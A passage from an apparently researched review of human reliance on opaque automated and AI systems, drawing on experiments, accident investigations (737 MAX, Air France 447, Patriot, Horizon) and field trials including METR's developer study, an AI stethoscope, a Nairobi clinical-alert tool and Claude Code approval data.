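Cognitive forcing changes how people work rather than what they know about the system. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people estimated the calories in photos of food, and some had to take an extra step, such as waiting before they could see the AI's explanation. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the extra steps reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

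A remedy that makes people rely on an AI less, without telling them when to do so, would probably make them follow it less often both when it is wrong and when it is right. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it changes the reliance level but may not reduce discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Xu and colleagues also had half of their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the others saw the AI's first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the order seemed to affect how people reached their diagnoses. Among physicians who got explanations in words, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's prediction first. This measure is crude because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues still recommend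 that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

In the heart-sound trial, answering first did not reliably protect physicians from a failing system. It may have worked better for the apartment prices because people who looked at an apartment without the formula could notice that it had too many bathrooms. The physicians, by contrast, had reason to doubt their own answers when the AI disagreed.

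### Teaching people where a system fails

In the worked example, telling the operator where the system fails gained six cases in 100. Of the remedies, this kind of training most directly tests whether ignorance of the error boundary does harm.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the label attributed it either to an AI or to an experienced radiologist. Doctors in both groups did much worse with wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, 28 percent of radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians never gave the right diagnosis. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, which supports the objection by Zwaan and colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever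 its source.

Wrong advice did a lot of harm on two X-rays with problems in places where human readers often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Doctors therefore most need to know about the system failures they are unlikely to notice themselves. Gaube and colleagues propose that doctors start by working through a library of test cases that show the system's strengths and weaknesses. They didn't test this, and they say it is an open question what such training should look like.

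Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested a simpler version in their experiments with birds, hotel reviews and satellite images. They gave some of their 225 participants short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could raise joint accuracy, both because people spotted more of the AI's failures and because they followed it more where it was accurate. The participants had the same AI and differed in what they knew about its errors, so this is direct evidence that not knowing about those errors can make a team perform worse. Such descriptions work best for failures that someone has already found and can describe briefly. They may also mislead people if the AI has been updated since they were written.

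Teaching people how a system works did not help them reject faulty suggestions in the writing-tool experiment by Rismani and colleagues.

### Conditions for a remedy to help

The remedies that helped gave people something they could use on the case in front of them. For the apartments, this was a message about an odd combination of rooms, and for the mazes, it was a path that visibly crossed a wall. The price formula was true and complete, but people had to work out what it implied for each apartment. Checking also had to take less effort than doing the task, so the same path helped when it was drawn on the maze but not when it was written as a list of directions.

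People also need enough knowledge to evaluate what they are shown. Explanations improved the average accuracy of dermatologists, who could compare them with what they saw on the skin. Members of the public often had no evidence except a fluent explanation, which supported whatever the AI had predicted.

Someone who correctly doubts the AI still has to find a better answer. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues gave people arguments for two answers instead of one. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubt is most useful on cases that people can solve themselves or pass to someone who can.

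The poor record of explanations is weak evidence against the claim that ignorance harms performance, because most of the explanations gave people arguments for an answer, or details of how the system worked, without telling them when it was likely to be wrong. A stronger test would randomly assign users of the same system to three groups: one told nothing about it, one told how it works, and one told where it fails. It would then compare each group's performance with that of the system alone and of people alone.

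## Accident investigations

Researchers cannot safely run experiments on pilots with passengers on board, so the best evidence on serious failures outside the laboratory comes from accident investigators and courts. They reconstruct what a system did, what its operators knew and why things went wrong. They have no comparison group, so when they name ignorance as a cause, they are judging what would probably have happened if the operators had known more.

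### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control software. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked. It acted only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If a sensor then showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle.

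Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. Neither the flight manuals nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) reconstructed the flight second by second in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall (a loss of lift when the wings meet the air too steeply). Within 40 seconds, the first officer had read out alerts that the captain's and first officer's displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. He asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's radar shows the altitude that the aircraft itself transmits, so he couldn't use the answer to work out which display was right.

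Just under two minutes after take-off, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain brought the nose back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again. This stopped MCAS for about two minutes, because it can't act with the flaps out, but the pilots had no reason to connect the two. They retracted the flaps again, apparently without discussing it, and MCAS restarted. A crew who knew that extended flaps disabled MCAS could have left them out.

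Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and for most of that time the captain kept bringing it back up. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. It was little help, because the pilots were supposed to steady the aircraft before comparing their airspeeds, and MCAS kept them from steadying it. Their readings also differed by only about 15 knots, below the checklist's 20-knot threshold for a fault.

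The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning how much he had been correcting the nose. The first officer corrected it too little with the switch, although he pulled back on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. A minute after he took control, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. Their captain had talked to an engineer who had just replaced the left sensor. When the column began to shake, he compared the instruments and worked out that his own were wrong. He then noticed the aircraft kept pitching down by itself, and flipped two switches that cut electric power to the tail adjustment. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the 90-minute flight.

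On March 10, 2019, the left sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then, the US Federal Aviation Administration had told pilots what a faulty sensor could do and instructed them to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew flipped the switches, but the tail was still pushing the nose down, and they could not correct it by hand. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered electric adjustments again, which means the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

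| | Lion Air, October 28 | Lion Air 610, October 29 | Ethiopian 302, March 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | about 21° | about 21° | about 59° |
| What pilots had been told | Nothing about MCAS | Nothing about MCAS | Symptoms of a faulty sensor and what to do |
| Use of the cutout switches | Off for most of the flight | Never used | Off, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

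The two Lion Air flights are unusually close to a controlled comparison, since the aircraft, the fault and the manuals were the same. The first crew flew safely once they had disconnected MCAS, which is some evidence that the crew and MCAS together performed worse than the crew alone. Their flight also shows that a crew could survive without knowing that MCAS existed. But the two crews differed. The first had a third pilot in the cockpit, who pointed out that the aircraft was diving. KNKT also found that talking to the engineer had helped the first captain identify the problem. The captain knew where a fault was likely, which was more useful than anything in the second crew's manuals.

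Even so, he did not fully understand what had happened, and this affected the next crew. In the aircraft's log he reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. He left out the shaking column, which he thought the airspeed problem had caused, and he didn't mention the cutout switches. The engineer who read the log in Jakarta therefore looked for a different fault.

A working alert might have prevented this. Boeing designed the aircraft to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert appeared only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, concluded that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in the next update. KNKT thinks that if the alert had appeared, the first crew would most likely have logged it, and engineers could then have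 found the faulty sensor.

### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots faced no shaking control column and no alerts about airspeed or altitude. Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and correct it immediately. On this basis, it classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

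Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with official guidance, but none of the three crews responded as expected. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not accounted for how several simultaneous alerts can make it harder to see which problem to deal with first. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, stressed in an NTSB statement that its recommendations did not include an analysis of the pilots' actions.

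Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. KNKT lists nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including the lack of guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for pilots to respond. Others are the reliance on a single sensor, a repair that left the sensor miscalibrated, the incomplete log and the crew's difficulty managing the emergency. According to training records, the first officer had already had trouble handling aircraft and finding the right checklist.

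KNKT defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and it doesn't rank the nine factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes a stronger claim by a KNKT investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The flight the evening before shows that the design, the faulty sensor and the missing guidance were not enough to cause a crash by themselves, but it doesn't show that each of them was necessary.

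In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's EAIB gave a single probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a faulty sensor. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the NTSB objected that the crew's handling of the emergency should also count as a cause. Both bodies had some connection to the parties involved. The EAIB reports to a ministry of the government that owns the airline, and the NTSB took part on behalf of the country where Boeing designed and built the aircraft.

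The official reports on the 737 MAX crashes describe software, called MCAS, that responded to a bad sensor as Boeing had designed it to. The Lion Air pilots could neither trust nor distrust MCAS, because they didn't know it was there. Some writers nevertheless attribute the crashes to too much trust in software. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023), for example, blames misplaced trust "at multiple levels" and erroneous code hidden in the software. Misplaced trust better describes Boeing's confidence in its design and the regulator's confidence in Boeing, which the paper also criticises.

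### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit. Without reliable airspeed data, the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb rapidly.

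The aircraft soon lost too much speed to stay in the air. FlightGlobal reports that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped just as the captain returned. But the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with its wings meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees.

The warning had stopped because the aircraft's computers were programmed to treat the sensor readings behind it as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The designers presumably did not expect an airliner to fly that slowly. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which is how to escape from a stall, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who did not know the rule could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

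There is no direct evidence that the co-pilots reasoned this way, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that they never mentioned the warning. If they did reason this way, this would be a clear example of opacity making a correct action look like a mistake. At most, the rule made recovery harder. It can't explain how the stall began, since the co-pilot had raised the nose before the warning stopped and kept it up while the warning sounded.

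In July 2012, France's investigation authority, the BEA, published its conclusions on the Air France 447 crash in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the last conclusion as the crew's "failure to diagnose the stall situation" and the resulting lack of any action that could have saved the aircraft. Several things made the stall hard to diagnose. The cockpit did not display the angle at which the wings met the air. A series of failure messages appeared, but none indicated that the airspeed probes were blocked. The co-pilots had also never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds.

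Some of the causes had little to do with what the crew understood. European regulators knew that ice could block these probes but had not required airlines to replace them. The two co-pilots also stopped working together effectively. According to Flying's summary, the investigators' recommendations included better training, more information on the instruments and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, which is the only one of these that deals with the misleading rule.

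The accident is weak evidence on whether people and automation do worse together than apart, because the autopilot had disconnected and the crew flew the last four minutes without it. It is better evidence for Bainbridge's concern that automation leaves people to handle the situations they have practised least.

### Patriot missile batteries

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Patriot missile battery had about one minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching object. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, but Patriot's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen on the jet.

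The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising typical threats but not identifying false alarms. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they had to cover the many kinds found worldwide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it.

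The crew knew how the system had labelled the aircraft, but nobody had taught them when such a label was likely to be wrong. The inquiry's finding about training is close to a claim that this ignorance of the system's error boundary contributed to the deaths. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was also probably not working, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

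Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This arrangement suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

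Because real missiles were rare, many of the alarms could be false even if the system was very accurate, as with tests for a rare disease. If the software had mistaken one mission in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles.

The board of inquiry's suggestion that the crew could have waited is also easier to accept in hindsight. If the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed them. Better training in false alarms would have helped only if crews could learn to recognise them within a minute. Otherwise, it would have made crews slower to fire at both friendly aircraft and enemy missiles.

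### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Horizon case involved no emergency, and the operators often doubted the system. From 1999, subpostmasters, who ran local branches of the British Post Office, had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

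Some of the shortfalls that Horizon showed were not real. In 2015, a subpostmaster in the Scottish village of Dalmellington was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen appeared to freeze. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Her branch then seemed to be £24,000 short.

Subpostmasters could see such a shortfall but usually could not trace its cause. They had no access to Fujitsu's log of known errors, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Many subpostmasters later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having these problems. Some came to believe they must have made a mistake, much as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence in their own answers while the AI was failing.

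In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its faults had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that about 1,000 people had been convicted based on Horizon's data. Williams found that Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but the organisation had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

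Fujitsu's engineers knew about many of Horizon's faults, so the opacity did not depend on the system being too complex for anyone to follow, and disclosure would have helped. Most of the harm did not come from subpostmasters trusting Horizon too much. Even a subpostmaster who rightly distrusted it could have to pay, because she couldn't prove that it was wrong. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

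Like Patriot's missile warnings, the shortfalls Horizon reported could often be false even if the system was nearly always right. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and that one in 10,000 of these monthly accounts shows a large false shortfall, or about 14 a year. If theft and carelessness cause another 14 real ones, half of the large shortfalls are false, even though Horizon is right 99.99 percent of the time.

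This is the clearest of the four cases in which ignorance of a system did harm, because the courts examined the faults in detail and the operators had time to look for them. But much of the blame lies with people who knew more about the system than the subpostmasters and did not tell them, a problem that better training for subpostmasters would not have solved.

### Learning from accidents

Investigations can uncover problems that researchers might not think to test. Boeing's simulator trials, for example, left out the alerts that came with a faulty sensor. An experiment on one pilot and one flight would have missed how an incomplete log misled the next crew. Investigations also show how people act when their own lives are at stake, which no laboratory can reproduce.

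Accident investigators can't easily discover how often opacity does no harm. If nine out of ten pilots don't fully understand their autopilot, then about nine out of ten accidents will involve such pilots, even if understanding the autopilot makes no difference to safety. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare accident rates for pilots who understand the system and similar pilots who don't.

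Flights on which the crew coped leave fewer records than crashes do. KNKT found that Boeing had 27 reports of the shaking-column warning activating during or shortly after take-off in a 737 between 2001 and 2018. The crew turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five, and the outcome of the remaining case is unknown. One of the five was the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash. Few people would have heard of that flight if the next crew had also coped. KNKT considers it a serious incident that should have been investigated, but the crew's report reached the airline's safety department outside office hours, and nobody there looked at it until the next day.

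Knowing the outcome can also distort an investigator's judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The Lion Air pilots had a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and eight changes of heading from air traffic control, with no indication of which problem mattered most. Anyone who has since read about MCAS can see that they should have used the cutout switches. The previous crew's success suggests that the right response was possible without hindsight, because they also didn't know what was wrong when they took off. But one success isn't enough to estimate how many crews would have found that response.

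The purpose of an investigation affects its findings too. Air accident investigators try to prevent the next accident, so they look for things that someone can change. KNKT warns that its reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose". A missing page in a manual is likely to be listed as a cause because it is easy to correct, but its inclusion doesn't show how much it contributed to the accident. Courts have to decide who is liable, and they usually hear only the evidence that the two sides can obtain.

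The systems in all four cases followed rules that engineers had written and investigators could look up. After an accident with a learned system, investigators would need the exact version of the model and the data it received, and might still have to run it on many similar cases to learn when it fails.

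## Field trials, usage records and operator surveys

Accident investigators mostly study what happened when things went wrong, while field trials cover ordinary work. In these trials, researchers decide at random who can use a system, so they can measure what difference it makes. Usage records and surveys cover many more people but usually lack a randomly assigned comparison group.

### What developers believed about their own speed

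*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial recorded both what operators thought a system did for them and what it actually did. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

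The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, but it increased the time by 19 percent (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards, they still estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20 percent. Outside experts also predicted reductions, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could choose whether to use it. Someone who knew when it would save time could have used it only then and been no slower on average. The slowdown was therefore a failure of augmentation, measured in time. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to accept a delay, but they didn't know AI was slowing them down.

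The participants could generally predict which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would change those times. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't.

Using the tools did not correct this mistake, perhaps because developers find out how long a task took but never how long it would have taken without AI. They could not have learned this from knowing exactly how Claude works either, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of opacity. Its results are strong evidence that people can misjudge how much a system helps them, but the researchers didn't vary what developers knew about the system. They could have tested one kind of ignorance by regularly showing half the developers how their times with and without AI compared.

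Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

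### What METR's later work has changed

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which started in August 2025 with newer tools and did not show the same slowdown. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

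METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concludes that the true savings were probably larger, since the missing tasks were those on which developers expected AI to help most.

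This conclusion assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the new data, modestly supports the assumption. It estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6 percent over the whole sample. The data are noisy, but the developers' predictions may have contained some information.

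METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both answers can be right, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but she would never have bothered to build it without AI.

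There are several reasons to doubt such large gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because knowing about the earlier trial made them more realistic. METR acknowledges that they may instead have overcorrected, or that AI may help less with their work.

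### Do people always expect too much?

Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed trials in software and medicine and concluded that expectations consistently exceed results. In one of those trials, however, programmers underestimated how much an AI tool had helped them. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes the experiment, in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Lobentanzer reports that those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 percent.

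The programmers with Copilot and the developers in METR's first trial estimated fairly similar gains from AI, 35 and 20 percent, although it greatly helped the first group and slowed the second. People may tend to report a moderate gain whatever the tool's actual effect. Two trials with different tools, tasks and participants can't establish this, but it would explain why people overestimate the benefit in one setting and underestimate it in another.

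A study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes, found a similar problem within a single group. Lobentanzer reports that 86.5 percent of the physicians thought they now spent less time on documentation, but overall this belief was not associated with the change in their measured time. Heavier use of the scribe was associated with a modest saving of about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each 10-point increase in use. The physicians were therefore right that scribes can save time but poor at judging whether they themselves had saved any, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

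Opacity probably does not explain that result, because a physician can read an entire draft note and still not know how long she would have taken to write it herself.

### A stethoscope that many practices stopped using

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as usual. The stethoscope recorded a patient's heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and three algorithms then gave yes-or-no results for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had not found more heart failure than the others. The ratio of detection rates was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

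According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure in the next 12 months, and 3.45 times more likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. But after 12 months, 70 percent of the practices that received it had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that nearly 40 percent had stopped altogether, and that one practice accounted for almost a fifth of all use.

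Low use could explain why the practices as a whole did not detect more heart failure. Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the device in practices with about 702,000 patients, so they used it on at most 1.8 percent of patients. If those examined had been at average risk, multiplying their detection rate by 2.33 would have increased the total by only about 2.4 percent, too little for the trial to detect. But they were probably at higher risk, because doctors tend to examine the hearts of people with symptoms.

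It is uncertain how much the device helped, because doctors decided whom to examine with it and may have chosen patients they already suspected of having heart disease. The researchers compared these patients with similar ones who had not had the examination, but a doctor's suspicion doesn't always appear in the records. Some of the extra diagnoses might therefore have been made without the device.

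Extra work seems to have been the main reason for disuse. In Medcalf's article *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic health records. Pillay reports that doctors had to enter the results by hand, and that they ranked better integration with the records above payment as a way to increase use. Pillay contrasts this with an American trial in which an AI checked heart tracings and sent alerts through the existing records system. Nearly all the doctors in that trial used the tool, and detection increased. This supports the explanation that extra work discouraged use, although the two tools differed in other ways.

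Distrust may also have played a part. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. That rate can be acceptable in a first check for a fairly uncommon disease. But false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and doctors may have concluded that the device was unreliable.

Workflow and trust are also hard to separate, because a doctor's willingness to type in a result depends partly on what she thinks it adds. A doctor who believed that the device doubled her chances of finding heart failure might put up with the typing. The trial didn't vary what doctors knew about the device's performance, so it can't show whether better information would have kept more of them using it.

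### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of AI Consult, a tool that gave clinicians advice without being asked. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed them. It showed a green signal if everything seemed fine, yellow for a small problem and red for a serious one. The 2025 trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own.

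Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinician. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard signs of a heart defect through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed it.

The trial did not show that patients did better overall with AI. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with AI and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reports that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment so rarely fails in primary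 care. The notes provided clearer evidence of augmentation. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether there was synergy.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 percent and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The panel judged 71.6 percent of these decisions unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so they must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Much of the underreliance therefore probably consisted of following only part of the advice.

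An earlier study of the same clinics also found overreliance. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The tool had made harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 consultations, clinicians used the tool's advice to remove a risk from their own first draft. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of consultations. This could reflect underreliance, but many of the notes may have needed no change.

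At that time, clinicians had to ask for the tool's advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they did so in 4 percent of consultations at first and in 47 percent eight months later. It warns that overconfident clinicians may not use such a tool. For example, a clinician who is sure that a baby has a cold won't ask for a second opinion. Having the tool check every note removes this obstacle, but clinicians in the later trial still often failed to follow good advice.

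Open distrust doesn't explain this well. In 2024, 99.5 percent of clinicians' feedback on the tool's advice was positive, though they gave feedback in only 31 percent of cases. Njeri told Michigan Public that the advice was helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. Time pressure may matter more, since her team can see five or six patients an hour. The studies can't separate these explanations, and neither the trial nor the safety review varied what clinicians knew about when the tool fails.

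### Approving what a coding agent does

Companies that run AI agents can observe how people supervise them during real work. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command, but users could have actions approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns rather than about 5 percent.

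Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the permission requests they received, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the requests entirely.

A higher approval rate could mean that users are better calibrated. Most actions are harmless, and an experienced user may have learned to let them through and watch for signs of trouble instead. A higher rate could also mean that users have become complacent, if a long run of harmless requests has taught them to click without reading. Approval rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two users each approve 97 percent of requests. One reads carefully and rejects all 10 dangerous requests along with 20 harmless ones. The other rejects 30 at random and lets through nearly all the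 dangerous ones.

The rise in interruptions fits the idea that experienced users monitor the agent more actively, but it also has a simpler explanation. Users who approve every action by hand can stop the agent by refusing, while those who approve actions automatically have to interrupt it. The comparison between new and experienced users also leaves out people who disliked the agent and gave up, so those who remain may have been more willing to trust it from the start. And since the agent asked for approval every time by default, some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted.

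Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out single actions. They may have been concentrating on the decisions that mattered most, but people can also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session, and only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline suggests complacency, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval.

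Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, offers some evidence for the calibration reading. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users who seemed to be experts in the subject of their task, compared with five for novices. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. People who delegated more therefore also tended to get better results.

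But Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was what a user asked the agent to verify, so people who checked its work well were more likely to count as experts. The study measured knowledge of the task rather than knowledge of when the agent fails. An accountant who knows which rules a program must follow can recognise a wrong result without knowing when the agent is likely to make mistakes.

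Permission requests show the command an agent is about to run, but a user who can't read the command doesn't know what she is approving. Burrell counts this lack of technical training as a source of opacity too.

Records from recent months are harder to interpret as evidence of trust. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. A user who keeps this default may have decided to trust the agent or may never have thought about it. She also relies on a second system and would have to learn how it fails.

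### What people report about AI

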